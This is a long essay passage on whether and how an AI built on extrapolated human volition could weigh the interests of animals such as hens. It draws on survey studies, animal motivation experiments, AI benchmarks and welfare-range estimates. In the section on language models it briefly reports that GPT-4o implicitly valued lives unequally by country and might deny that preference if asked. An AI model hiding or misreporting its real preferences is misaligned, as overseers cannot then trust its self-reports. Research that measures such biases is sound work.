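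With one passenger on each boat, 85% of adults saved the human over a dog and 8% saved the dog. When the choice was between a human and a pig, 93% saved the human and 3% saved the pig. When it was between one human and 100 dogs, 61% of adults still saved the human. The children were much less likely to save the human. Given one human and one dog, 35% saved the human and 28% saved the dog, and 71% saved 100 dogs over one human.

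An adult who would save one human rather than 100 dogs values a dog's life at less than a hundredth of a human stranger's. By comparison, the average coefficient must be above 0.05, or one twentieth, in the right-hand column of the table, where people care about all humans equally. If most adults felt about hens as they do about dogs or pigs, they would prefer option F.

However, the total depends on the average, which a few people can raise a great deal. In the choice between a human and a pig, 3% of adults chose the pig and about 4% couldn't decide. If all of these people valued a pig as much as a human, their coefficient would be 1, and the average would be 0.07 even if everyone else gave pigs no weight. That would be enough for option A. These people are only roughly 15 of the 222 adults, but their answers matter most for the sum. Their answers are also the least reliable, because some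 may have answered carelessly or used "can't decide" to avoid an unpleasant question.

Other methods give different results. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, describe an experiment in which 140 people divided $100 between a charity for humans and one for animals, presented as equally good at reducing suffering. On average, people gave $68 to the humans and $32 to the animals. Anyone following the simple formula above would give everything to whichever charity they thought did more good, so this split does not mean that people valued an animal at about half a human. They seem to want both groups to get something. The formula assumes that the thousandth hen matters as much to them as the first, which may not be true.

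The formula also leaves out rules against harming. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) reports ten experiments, with 4,662 participants, on when people would sacrifice a few individuals to save many. In one experiment, 905 Americans read that a virus would kill 100 individuals unless researchers infected and killed ten healthy ones of the same species to find a vaccine. When the individuals were humans, 65% answered that killing the ten could never be right, however many it saved, compared with 25% when they were pigs.

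Part of this gap may have little to do with caring less about animals' welfare. In a follow-up with 113 people, some dilemmas offered a good reason to cause harm and others only a selfish one, so the researchers could measure reluctance to harm separately from the wish to help as many as possible. People were much less reluctant to harm pigs than humans. Their wish to help as many as possible did not differ significantly between pigs and humans, and was if anything slightly stronger for pigs.

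The rule protecting humans is very strong when human and animal interests conflict. Kahane and Caviola report that 83.8% of participants thought it right to kill ten pigs to save 100 humans, while 4.2% thought it right to kill ten humans to save 100 pigs. For 83.8%, no number of pigs could justify killing the ten humans, an answer that no coefficient can represent. But 46.5% also ruled out killing ten humans to save any number of humans, so much of the objection is to killing people at all.

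The worked case is about how well individuals live, and people seem to judge this differently from killing. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) reports three studies with 472 participants in all. Participants thought torturing an animal was worse than killing it, but for humans this difference was much smaller or reversed. After the analysis accounted for how participants rated each species' mind, the preference for humans played a smaller part in judgments about suffering than in judgments about killing. Answers about the sinking boats may therefore understate how much people would give up to improve hens' lives.

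Real choices provide some evidence too. Kahane and Caviola describe a study of 208 students in Oxford who heard about a planned medical project that would hurt either 50 human infants or 50 young pigs to help thousands of others of the same species. The students believed the project was real and could give part of their £3 payment to a campaign against it. They gave 52 pence on average for the infants and 21 pence for the pigs.

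### What might change after reflection

CEV would correct people's factual mistakes, including some about animals' minds. According to *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, a 2025 article, adults tend to play down the intelligence and sentience of farmed animals. If they learned that hens feel more than they had assumed, their concern would probably grow.

But knowledge alone might not change much. Wilks and colleagues found that children and adults rated the minds of humans, dogs and pigs similarly but made very different choices. In another experiment that Kahane and Caviola describe, 203 people considered killing ten individuals to save 100, where the individuals were either puppies or human patients who had permanently lost the capacity to feel. People judged it more wrong to kill the patients, although they knew that only the puppies could suffer.

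Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, tested this by separating species from intelligence. They told participants a story in which a magical snowfall made some humans and monkeys very clever and others much less so, while all of them were equally able to feel. There were 122 participants in the United States and 185 in Spain, about half of them children. In both countries, adults favored humans over monkeys more than children did, regardless of the individuals' intelligence. Adults also tended to favor the cleverer of two individuals of the same species. Children in the American sample showed no significant preference for the cleverer individual.

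Children's answers suggest that adults learn much of their strong preference for humans. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) also found a weaker preference in children, both in preventing harm and in handing out snacks. But children know less than adults and have heard fewer arguments, so their answers don't show what adults would want after reflection. Learned attitudes can change, but we can't tell from this which way they would change under extrapolation, since people also learn the view that slavery is wrong.

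Kahane and Caviola think part of the preference for humans is a bias. In a study of 257 people, those who gave more weight to species membership also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.32) and sexism (0.41). Other research found that meat-eaters expressed more speciesist views after reading ethical arguments for vegetarianism than after reading health arguments, as if to defend what they ate. Kahane and Caviola conclude that a defensible view would leave a considerably smaller gap between humans and animals, but they think it premature to dismiss the preference altogether. Someone might examine this evidence and still favor humans, much as people favor their own families without thinking it a mistake.

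No survey can settle which views would survive extrapolation, because participants answer after reading a few paragraphs, while CEV refers to people who have considered everything relevant. Most of the participants were also from Western countries, and the adults in the original boat experiment earned 40 cents for answering online.

Even people who care about animals may want things that are bad for animals. Tomasik gives the example of people who want to keep nature free from human interference despite the suffering of wild animals. Some of them might change their minds if they understood how animals starve, fall ill or are eaten alive, but Tomasik expects that others would not. He compares them with non-religious opponents of abortion who have thought hard about it and still think it wrong, while others have thought just as hard and disagree.

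Such a person needs another term in the formula. Their utility might be

*U* = *h* + *c* × *A* + *v* × *N*

where *N* is how untouched nature is and *v* is how much they care about that. A person with a high *c* may still oppose helping wild animals if their *v* is high enough. The argument about determined minorities then works against the animals, because nature lovers can be determined too. A reply under Tomasik's essay points out that there are hundreds of organizations for preserving the environment and almost none for reducing the suffering of wild animals.

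Tomasik adds that there are countless ways to extrapolate a person. Human values are a jumble of intuitions, and procedures that happen to emphasize different ones could reach very different results. A person's concern for wild animals might prevail under one procedure and their love of wilderness under another.

### Language models trained on present attitudes

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, show roughly what an AI would do if it copied human attitudes to animals without idealizing those attitudes. They learn from human writing, and developers then train many of them further on people's rankings of their answers. As Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Positive Alignment*, training on rankings works the same way whatever values the rankings express.

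In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same sinking-boat dilemmas. The models nearly always saved one human, even over 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than American adults had shown. Yet the models expressed less speciesist views than people did on a questionnaire with items such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to". They scored between 1.8 and 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with about 3.6 for 1,122 Americans.

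A third test suggests that the models may favor humans over pigs mainly because people usually describe humans as cleverer. The models had to choose between a human and a chimpanzee with a deadly disease, after reading how intelligent each was. When the two were equally intelligent, every model was indifferent. When the chimpanzee was more intelligent, five of the seven models favored the chimpanzee, while human participants still favored the human. But the wording of the dilemma drew attention to intelligence, and the models might have responded the same way to any other trait it emphasized.

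The same researchers also wrote SpeciesismBench, a set of 1,003 remarks such as praise for a pigskin jacket. They asked 17 models whether each remark was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the remarks speciesist but only 34% wrong. They called remarks about fur wrong more often (49%) than remarks about meat (28%), roughly in line with Western custom. When asked to continue sentences about killing or eating an animal, models refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins, but mostly complied for pigs, cows and chickens.

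More capable models did not condemn more of the remarks. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet called 30%, 19% and 21% of them wrong. Jotautaitė and colleagues regard this as weak evidence against the assumption that aligning AI with human interests will automatically align it with animals' interests. The figures describe models from 2025 and earlier, all of which developers have since replaced. Another 2025 benchmark, AnimalHarmBench by Kanepajs and colleagues, tests whether models' answers to Reddit questions and artificial ones risk promoting harm to animals.

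A more general method could yield a model's own coefficient for hens. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and worked out a utility for each outcome from the choices. For *N* units of some good *X*, such as human lives in one country or animals of one species, they fitted the curve

*U*<sub>X</sub>(*N*) = *a*<sub>X</sub> ln(*N*) + *b*<sub>X</sub>

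The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of the quantities at which their utilities are equal. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly.

With a logarithmic curve, going from 100 hens to 1,000 adds the same utility as going from 10 to 100. The exchange rate can then depend on how many humans and hens are compared. Suppose a model values one human as much as 100 hens, and its *a* for hens is half its *a* for humans. It would value ten humans as much as 10,000 hens, so the rate would rise from 100 hens per human to 1,000. An AI with such preferences would give very large populations of animals much less weight than the simple sum does.

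Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly. They simulated the assembly with a language model, using profiles based on United States census data, and trained a small model to match the assembly's choices. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This is a small-scale example of indirect inclusion, since any weight for animals had to come from the simulated citizens.

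### What developers tell their models about animals

Developers can also write concern for animals into a model's rules. Some train their models on a constitution, a list of principles that the model uses to review and revise its own answers. The advocacy group Animal Ethics says in *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* (2026) that the constitution for Anthropic's Claude refers to the "welfare of animals and all sentient beings". The group calls this a limited step and argues that most developers still understand harm as harm to people, institutions or property.

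Animal Ethics wants AI systems to eventually give the interests of all sentient beings comparable weight. As a first step, it proposes that they avoid causing serious suffering when they can do so without significantly sacrificing their other goals. For example, an autonomous vehicle would take a slightly different route to spare wild animals. In the worked case, this rule would probably allow option F, because each human would lose half of their scale under option A. It would require option A if that loss fell to something like 0.01, the same level at which a single determined human could protect the hens.

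Such a rule protects animals even if few people care about them, because the developer has decided in advance that it will. Yudkowsky wanted to keep decisions like this out of CEV, since they favor people who care about animals over people who don't. The protection also lasts only as long as the developer keeps the rule.

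## What an animal would want after extrapolation

If the 1,000 hens in the worked case belong to the extrapolation base, the AI has to find out which option each of them would want. The case has so far assumed that a hen would want whatever is better for itself, but a procedure built on volitions has to derive the hen's wish from the hen's own mind. Arbital lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person (more knowledge, more arguments and more self-knowledge), and all three are hard to apply to a hen.

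### Extrapolating a hen step by step

A hen about to lay an egg wants an enclosed place. If the hen pushes at the right-hand door when the nest box is behind the left-hand one, the AI can reasonably conclude that it wants the left-hand door, just as Fred wanted the box with the diamond. The hen could have learned where the nest box was by looking. But the AI can't simply add to the hen's knowledge the fact that the flock will be slaughtered in the spring, because a hen presumably has no concept of slaughter or of next spring, and the AI would have to add those concepts first.

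In Yudkowsky's example, if Fred gets the empty box, he is disappointed, later wishes he had chosen differently, and doesn't get what he was really after. He would also have chosen the other box if he had known which one was empty. These are all reasons to give Fred box B, but they may not all apply to a hen. A hen may be happier in one pen than another without being able to look back on its choice or understand the fact that should have changed it.

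Being persuaded by an argument takes more mental abilities than learning a fact. Someone who is talked out of revenge understands claims about the future and weighs them against other things they care about. A hen can learn from experience that a door is heavy, but nobody can persuade it with an argument to let a weaker hen eat first, because it has no language.

Some animals seem to notice their own states. Researchers taught pigs to press one lever when a drug made them anxious and to alternate between two levers otherwise, and the pigs then pressed the anxiety lever when other things made them anxious. Rats and pigeons sometimes decline difficult tests, as if they knew they were unsure. But these animals may detect a state without being conscious of it, and extrapolation also requires an opinion about the state. The campaigner against green shoes drops the cause after coming to dislike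 their own bitterness. A hen that pecks weaker hens has no ideal of a gentler hen, so nothing in its mind determines whether the extrapolated hen should still want to peck.

### Whether the question has an answer

Yudkowsky's definition lets people exclude desires that they would not want the AI to consider. A dog has no wish about which of its desires should count. Some critics conclude that a dog has no extrapolated volition, so research on dogs could not discover one.

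Moret replies that humans lack the necessary capacities too. No human can take in everything a superintelligence knows or consider every relevant argument, so the AI has to add those abilities to its model of a person, just as it would for a squirrel. Squirrels may not reflect on their values, but they have goals, at least to have good experiences and avoid bad ones.

This reply works for knowledge and speed of thought, where humans also fall far short of the ideal. It works less well for wishes about one's own wishes. Fred already hopes to become someone who doesn't hate, and the AI can follow that hope, however vague, when it decides which future Fred to model. A dog offers no such guidance. Designers could adopt a rule for dogs, such as counting all their present desires, but the rule would come from them rather than from the dogs. A dog's extrapolated volition may therefore be undefined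 until someone chooses a procedure, and different procedures may give different results.

The choice may hardly matter for the simplest animals. If a roundworm wants anything, its wants change so little that extrapolation might leave them as they were.

### What hens will work for

Every procedure has to start from what the animal wants now, which researchers can study without language. In a choice test, an animal picks between two resources, often at the fork of a Y-shaped maze. Poultry Hub (2012) describes maze tests in which hens chose dust more quickly than they chose the company of other hens. The result may depend on details such as how long the hen can stay with its choice.

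A choice test shows which resource an animal prefers but not how much it wants either one. As *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?* explains, researchers measure how much an animal wants a resource by making it overcome a harder and harder obstacle, and they often compare this effort with the effort it makes for food. In *Pekin ducks are motivated to lay in their preferred nest substrate*, ducks could always enter a nest with their least preferred material. To reach their favorite material, they had to push a door whose weight increased in steps to 120% of their body weight.

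In *The Value of Environmental Resources to Domestic Hens*, Cooper and Appleby (2003) used a locked door that opened once a hen had pushed hard enough for long enough. Twelve hens worked to reach a nest box at 80, 60, 40 or 20 minutes before laying. They later worked to return to a home pen with food after one to four hours shut in the nest pen. The closer a hen was to laying, the harder it worked for the nest. At 40 minutes before laying, the hens worked about as hard for the nest as they did for the home pen after four hours away, and at 20 minutes they worked harder.

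This result also creates a problem for extrapolation. A hen's wish for a nest rises steeply within an hour and presumably fades after the egg is laid, so an AI that modeled the hen at noon could reach a different conclusion from one that modeled it at dawn. The hen can't say which of these states represents it better, as a person could about their moods.

The effort an animal makes to get something also depends on the equipment. *Broiler Chicks’ Motivation for Different Wood Beddings and Amounts of Soiling* notes that a chick feels at most about half the weight of a swinging door, so the same door could represent different percentages of body weight in different studies. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between experiments, and especially than comparisons between species.

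### Hungry birds that cross water to look for food

An experiment on broiler breeders, the parents of meat chickens, shows how far an animal's wants can diverge from its health. People have bred these birds to grow so fast that they become obese and often die early if they eat as much as they like. Farms therefore feed them as little as a third of what they would eat. Earlier researchers had measured hunger by how often the birds would peck a key for food. By that measure, underfed breeders were 3.6 times as motivated as freely fed birds that had gone 72 hours without food. But hungry birds peck more anyway, so pecking the key may not have been much of a burden.

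Dixon, Brocklehurst and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour*, made the birds walk through water instead, which hens dislike. They divided 60 young females into groups fed the usual commercial ration, twice that amount or three times that amount. Each bird started on one platform and could cross a trough of water to another, where it could scratch and peck in wood shavings that never contained food. Over eight tests, the researchers lengthened the trough from half a meter to four meters and deepened the water from 8 millimeters to about 11 centimeters, so that the birds got their bodies wet in the last two tests.

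The hungriest birds last crossed successfully at test 6.3 on average, compared with 2.3 for birds on double rations and 3.0 for birds on triple rations. About 60% to 65% of the hungriest birds were still crossing in the later tests. Once across, they also spent more of their time foraging, peaking at 87% compared with 11% for birds on triple rations.

Underfed birds are more active in general, which may explain some of the difference. But their willingness to cross deep water, and what they did on the other side, suggest that they badly wanted to look for food. Animals also seem able to want an activity, such as foraging, even when it never brings the usual reward.

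Experiments like these show that chickens have strong wants, but not whether they have belief-like preferences, meaning judgments that something is good or bad. On an undemanding view, a hen that feels pain is judging that something is bad, because the feeling represents the situation as one to escape. On stricter views, the hen would also need a general concept of badness, or some awareness of its own judgment.

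Preferences about a whole life, such as a preference for a short life with plenty of food over a longer hungry one, seem to require even more, because the animal would have to remember its past and imagine different futures. Someone could reply that a person with severe amnesia might judge their whole life by how they feel at the moment, and that a hen's present feelings could count as the same kind of judgment. The hen would then have an opinion about its life, but one that ignored its past and future.

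### Adding only facts

Deciding whether to give an underfed breeding animal more food is a good test of how an AI might extrapolate an animal's preferences.

The most cautious procedure keeps the breeder bird's present preferences and adds only facts that the bird could use, such as which door leads to the food. Its output is the choice the bird would make now with that information, which would almost certainly be to eat.

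This stays close to the real animal, in keeping with Yudkowsky's advice that people helping a friend should not extrapolate further than the friend would readily agree with. But it leaves out the most important fact, that a full diet would make the bird ill months later. The AI could try to turn that fact into an experience by running a model of the bird through a well-fed life and an underfed one, then letting the model choose. But to compare them, the model would have to remember both lives and judge them as wholes, which a real bird probably can't do.

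Adding facts also works badly when an animal lives in conditions its instincts didn't evolve for. A small fish behaves sensibly in its native stream, but in a tank its behavior may kill it in several ways. In the breeder's case, the appetite is partly a product of human breeding.

### Modeling an animal that can reason

Moret's proposal goes much further. The AI would model the bird's mind in detail, give the model the ability to reason and reflect, and find out what the resulting mind wanted. The enhanced bird might accept smaller meals for the sake of its health. It might instead want farmers to stop breeding birds with such appetites, or it might lose interest in food and come to care about something unrelated, such as geometry.

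Which of these it wanted would depend on how the AI enhanced it, and there are many ways to make a chicken able to reason. Yudkowsky warns that a process isn't extrapolation just because someone calls it that. For example, a program could model Fred as a potted plant and infer his wishes from how the leaves wave. Designers who gave a dog more intelligence might also remove its interest in rank and teach it to enjoy art. The dog might be content afterward, but its new wishes would reflect the designers' tastes more than anything it had wanted before.

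Baum doubts that idealization reliably improves even human views. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong. If everyone acted on that conclusion, humanity would end. Baum also asks whether the idealized person should reflect alone or in a group, and for how long. If hens reflected in a group, designers would have to decide who else is in it. Enhanced hens raised among humans might adopt human values, while those raised only among other hens might develop values no human would understand.

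### Letting an observer judge the animal's welfare

The remaining procedure leaves out the animal's volition and estimates how well its life would go under each option, giving welfare levels like those in the worked case. It combines evidence about the animal's health, stress, behavior and choices with a view about what makes a life good for that kind of animal. Poultry Hub recommends combining evidence in this way, because a hen's choices alone don't show how much it suffers without the thing it chose.

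The evidence conflicts for the breeder bird. The animal welfare scientist Marian Dawkins has proposed that good welfare means being healthy and having what you want, and farmers find it difficult to give these birds both. Whether an observer would feed them more depends on whether the observer cares more about hunger or disease. The observer might instead recommend a slower-growing breed, but that would not help the birds already alive.

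Such an observer acts as a proxy, like someone who votes on behalf of an absent friend. Baum discusses proxies mainly for beings that nobody can observe, such as future people, but his questions about who should be the proxy and how to find out the proxy's view also apply to hens. A farmer, a vet and an animal rights campaigner might give different answers on a hen's behalf. Unlike an absent voter, a hen that disliked the result could not choose another proxy next time.

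In one respect, welfare is a better guide to what animals want than to what humans want, because human commitments often override enjoyment. Arbital considers someone whose preferences between pizza toppings are circular, and suggests that a helper could measure which topping the person enjoys most. But if the person is a vegetarian, giving them pepperoni because it would taste best would not help them. As far as anyone knows, hens have no such commitments, so an observer who goes by a hen's enjoyment and health will override fewer of its wishes.

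Some proposals for including animals don't extrapolate their preferences. In *AI Alignment*, Peter Singer, Soenke Ziesche and colleagues argue that people should prevent harm to animals when they can do so without significant sacrifice. An AI could follow that rule if it knew what harms a hen, even if it didn't know what a wiser hen would want.

### Whether an enhanced hen has authority over the original

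The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that CEV would in effect replace humanity, because the extrapolated people would differ so much from the present ones. Moret answers that the AI would change only its models of people and animals, not the people and animals themselves. He adds that a large gap between present and extrapolated values is desirable because it keeps the AI from making today's mistakes permanent.

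The modeled hens might still ask the AI to enhance the actual hens. Moret thinks a hen could survive this as the same individual. If a hen is essentially a living organism, it survives as long as its bodily processes continue. If it is essentially a mind, the change must meet conditions that Moret takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It must be gradual and preserve the hen's existing abilities, its memories and many of its basic desires. Bostrom also requires a person to choose each step freely. A hen can't do this, so for animals Moret adopts a weaker condition, that the process must not undermine their control over their own lives.

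Even if the enhanced hen is the same individual as the original, it doesn't follow that its wishes should decide how the original lives. An adult is the same individual as the baby they once were, but we can't learn what the baby wanted from the adult's liking for coffee. LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition*, an article on extrapolated volition as a theory of what is right, gives the example of a pill that makes you want to kill people. The pill would create a version of you that wanted to kill, but killing would still be wrong.

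An enhancement could resemble this pill or an education. For humans, LessWrong distinguishes the two by which changes of mind the person would accept as the result of valid arguments. A hen has no standards for valid arguments, so the designers would have to supply them. The enhanced hen's approval can't show that they chose well, because a mind that had taken the pill might also approve of it.

One possible remedy is to ask the enhanced hen what it would want for its original self, rather than what it wants now. The philosopher David Sobel objected that an ideal adviser might find its former life so limited that it would recommend death. A reader's comment on the Arbital page suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the original could have acquired with enough time and resources. That might solve the problem for humans, but no amount of time would teach a hen to reason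 about its life, so the hen could again only be given more facts. An adviser allowed to consider only what is good for the original hen would be doing much the same job as an observer judging its welfare.

### Predators and other strange wishes

Enhancement could also preserve wishes that people would regret including, such as many wild animals' desire to hunt. Moret replies that the victims' wish to escape suffering would outweigh such desires.

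Whether the victims' wishes prevail depends on how many victims there are for each predator. Suppose the AI adds up wishes by strength. If *n* victims each have a wish of strength *v* to be left alone, and the predator has a wish of strength *p* to hunt them, the victims prevail when

*n* × *v* > *p*

If a fox eats 100 rabbits in its life, the rabbits' wishes together outweigh the fox's as long as each is more than a hundredth as strong. The rabbits could therefore outweigh the fox even if its wish is much stronger than any one rabbit's because it would starve without prey. But victims don't always outnumber the animals that harm them. Some parasitic wasps lay dozens of eggs in a single living caterpillar. With 50 larvae to one caterpillar, the caterpillar's wish would have to be more than 50 times as strong as each larva's to outweigh theirs, though caterpillars and wasp larvae may not be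 sentient.

A superintelligence could reduce the conflict by feeding the fox some other way. The fox might still want to hunt, as the hungry breeders wanted to forage where there was no food. An artificial rabbit might satisfy that wish, unless an enhanced fox knew the difference and cared about it.

Yudkowsky's rule that blocking an action should take less agreement than approving one also helps victims, but mainly against new cruelty. It would make it easier for prey to block a plan to stock another planet with foxes. On Earth, foxes would go on eating rabbits if the AI did nothing, so the prey would need the greater agreement required to make the AI intervene.

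Moret's reply is strongest against wishes that would cause extreme suffering and weaker against strange wishes that would do milder harm. For example, enhanced squirrels might want to replace cities with oak forest, and their wishes could prevail if there were enough of them. The humans who had to move would lose something important, but they would not be in agony.

### Combining human preferences with animal welfare

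Given these difficulties, a designer might extrapolate the humans' preferences and use an observer's judgment of the hens' welfare. The AI would then combine two different quantities, because a human's reflective preference can concern anything in the world, including other people, wilderness and hens, while a hen's welfare concerns only that hen's life.

As a result, the hens' interests can count twice. In the worked case, option A lowers the ten humans' summed welfare by 5 and raises the hens' by 100. Suppose the designer gives each unit of hen welfare a weight of 0.02, leaving aside how anyone would find that number. The hens' gain is then worth 2, and option F wins. Now suppose that each human, on reflection, also gives each unit of hen welfare a weight of 0.01. Together the ten humans add 0.1, which raises the total weight to 0.12. The hens' gain is now worth 12, and option A wins, even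 though nobody's welfare has changed.

Combining human and animal preferences can also work against animals, because a human's wish to leave nature alone counts toward the total, while a wild animal's preferences concern only its own life.

A designer could avoid the mixture by using welfare for everyone, but then the AI would ignore what people want on reflection, including the vegetarian's refusal of pepperoni. Counting only what humans want for their own lives would stop the double counting, but it would also exclude their concern for anyone else. If the AI added only facts to everyone's preferences, Fred's volition might still include killing Steve, since his hatred doesn't depend on a factual mistake. Moret's proposal extrapolates humans and animals alike, but it relies on the wishes of enhanced animals, whose authority to decide for real animals is doubtful.

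## Measuring human and animal welfare on one scale

An AI that adds up gains and losses needs one unit for humans and hens, whether it works with their welfare or with their extrapolated preferences. In the worked case, the humans together lose 5 under option A and the hens gain 100, each on their own species' scale. If *w* is the value of a hen's full scale in human units, the hens' gain is worth 100 × *w*, and option A comes out ahead when

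100 × *w* > 5, or *w* > 0.05

The designer therefore needs to know whether a hen's scale is worth more than a twentieth of a human's. Published methods give values both above and below a twentieth.

### Why choices do not supply the unit

An individual's choices show which outcomes have higher utility for it, and its choices between gambles show the relative sizes of the differences. Suppose a hen is indifferent between a floor covered in litter and a coin toss between a nest box and a bare cage. The utility of the litter must then be halfway between the other two. The numbers could be 0 for the cage, 5 for the litter and 10 for the nest box, but 0, 5,000 and 10,000 would describe the hen's preferences equally well.

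In general, if a function *u* fits an individual's choices, so does

*v* = *a* × *u* + *b*

for any positive *a* and any *b*. The constant *b* cancels out when the same individuals exist under both options, but the multiplier *a* does not. If the AI multiplied every hen's utilities by 1,000, no hen would act differently, yet the hens' gain would count a thousand times as much in the total.

Experiments with weighted doors have the same limitation. They can show how much a hen wants a nest compared with food, but not how strong either desire is compared with a human's. A human who pushes a heavier door may just have stronger muscles. Harsanyi's theorem, a well-known argument for adding up utilities, also does not determine the multipliers for each being's utility. They have to come from a rule the designer adopts or from evidence about how strongly different beings feel.

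### Giving every being the same range

The simplest rule gives every being's scale the same length, so the best life a hen can have counts as much as the best life a human can have. Then *w* is 1, the hens gain 100, and option A wins easily. With this rule, the designer doesn't have to judge how much a hen feels, and the rule looks impartial.

The philosopher Tatjana Višak has defended the stronger claim that all welfare ranges really are equal. One argument for equal ranges appeals to evolution. Pain and pleasure help an animal choose between its options, so a hen needs feelings that distinguish bad from worse, but this doesn't require its worst pain to be milder than a human's. *Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer, 2024) includes a chapter that rejects Višak's arguments. The evolutionary argument is also open to doubt, because animals that make finer distinctions might need a wider range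 of intensities to make them.

Equal ranges are also hard to believe for the simplest animals. If springtails and soil mites are sentient, the rule gives each of them a scale as long as a human's.

A related rule assigns 1 to each individual's best option and 0 to their worst, considering only the options available. In the worked case, every human then loses 1 under option A and every hen gains 1, so the option that benefits more individuals wins. An individual who would barely notice the difference counts as much as one whose life would be ruined. Giving everyone's utilities the same variance produces the same result when there are only two options.

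The scores can also change when the set of options changes. Suppose the designer adds a third option, which nobody prefers, that leaves the humans at 0.8 and the hens at 0. A hen's available range is now 0.4, and moving from F to A covers only a quarter of it. Adding the option therefore reduces the hens' total gain from 1,000 to 250.

### Counting neurons

Instead of fixing the scale by a rule, a designer could estimate it from something measurable. Budolfson and Spears, in *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, point out that economists already do this for people. They can't observe welfare directly, so they use consumption as a proxy and assume a formula that connects the two. Budolfson and Spears suggest doing the same across species, with the number of neurons as one possible proxy. If *n* is the number of neurons in an average member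 of a species, the value of a hen's scale is

*w* = (*n*<sub>hen</sub> / *n*<sub>human</sub>)<sup>ψ</sup>

The exponent ψ sets how steeply welfare rises with the number of neurons. The welfare in a whole life is calculated by multiplying this neuron-based figure by how well the animal is doing compared with the best for its species, and by how long it lives.

For a rough category of wild birds, they assume 150 million neurons, compared with 86 billion for a human. A year of a bird's life then has 0.0017 times the potential of a human year if ψ is 1, and 0.000003 times if ψ is 2. If a warmer climate caused the loss of a million years of bird life, that would equal about 1,700 human years with ψ at 1 and three with ψ at 2.

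Chickens have roughly 220 million neurons, more than that average, which gives a chicken-to-human ratio of about 0.0026. In the worked case, the hens' gain is then worth 0.26, less than the humans' loss of 5, so option F wins. If we count only forebrain neurons, about 61 million in a chicken and 21 billion in a human, the ratio is 0.0029 and option F still wins.

The exponent matters much more than the choice of brain region. If ψ is one half, *w* is the square root of 0.0026, or about 0.051, and option A narrowly wins. We can't tell from neuron counts alone which exponent is right. Budolfson and Spears choose theirs partly on moral grounds and recommend testing whether a decision changes across a range of exponents, rather than settling on one.

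Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight* lists several reasons to use neuron counts: researchers can in principle measure them, they correlate to some extent with relevant cognitive abilities, and using them is better than leaving animals out. But extra neurons may control a larger body or support language without making pain any worse. Rethink Priorities therefore advises against using neuron counts as the only proxy, but gives them some weight alongside evidence about what animals can do.

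Researchers have also considered asking people how many years as a healthy pig would make up for losing one year of healthy human life. But respondents have no experience of being a pig, and they may prefer human life only because it is familiar. They may also be thinking of swine flu or slaughter, which have nothing to do with how much a pig can feel.

### Estimating welfare ranges from many traits

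Fischer led a project at the research organization Rethink Priorities that estimated welfare ranges from a large number of traits. The project defines a welfare range as the difference between the best and worst welfare an individual can have at a given time. It assumes hedonism, the view that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, so the range depends on how intense an animal's best and worst feelings can be. Humans may enjoy a greater variety of pleasures than hens do, but that variety doesn't widen their welfare range.

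The team began with theories about what pleasure and pain do. Pleasure and pain may represent things as good or bad, let an animal compare options on a common scale, or help it learn. Each theory suggests traits, such as more complex concepts, more complex decisions, or a richer emotional life, that might go with more intense feelings.

Next, the team chose traits that could serve as evidence of these abilities. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* covers more than 90 of them in 11 farmed species. The traits include parental care and reversal learning, the ability to drop a response that used to bring a reward and switch to a different one. Reviewers searched the scientific literature and judged whether each species probably has each trait. They usually recorded "unknown" when they found no relevant studies.

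The team then used several models to turn these judgments into numbers. The simplest model adds up the traits, so an animal with half of the traits humans have gets a range of 0.5. Other models can give some traits more weight than others. The team left out a model that made all ranges equal, because people could accuse it of favoring animals, and another that was missing too much data. It ran the remaining models many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which produced a spread of results for each species.

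The team adjusted these results in two ways. First, it allowed for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do. The evidence for this is that some animals can still see a light flickering at speeds where it looks steady to humans. The team gave this only partial weight, because it put the chance that such differences exist and matter morally at about 70%, and the chance that flicker perception roughly tracks them at about 40%. Second, it adjusted for the chance that the animal feels nothing. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the technical note behind the estimates, gives chickens a mean probability of sentience of 0.876.

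The estimates below, from 2023, include both adjustments. Humans are at 1.

| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
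| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

Fischer's 2024 book keeps the basic method but revises the estimates. The new means for pigs (0.44) and chickens (0.40) are close to the earlier medians, but those for carp (0.24) and black soldier flies (0.073) are much higher.

With the 2023 median for chickens, the hens in the worked case gain 33 and the humans lose 5, so option A wins. The table below compares the scales.

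| Scale | *w* | Hens' gain, in human units | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every range equal | 1 | 100 | A |
| Rethink Priorities, median | 0.332 | 33 | A |
| Rethink Priorities, 5th percentile | 0.002 | 0.2 | F |
| Neuron ratio | 0.0026 | 0.26 | F |
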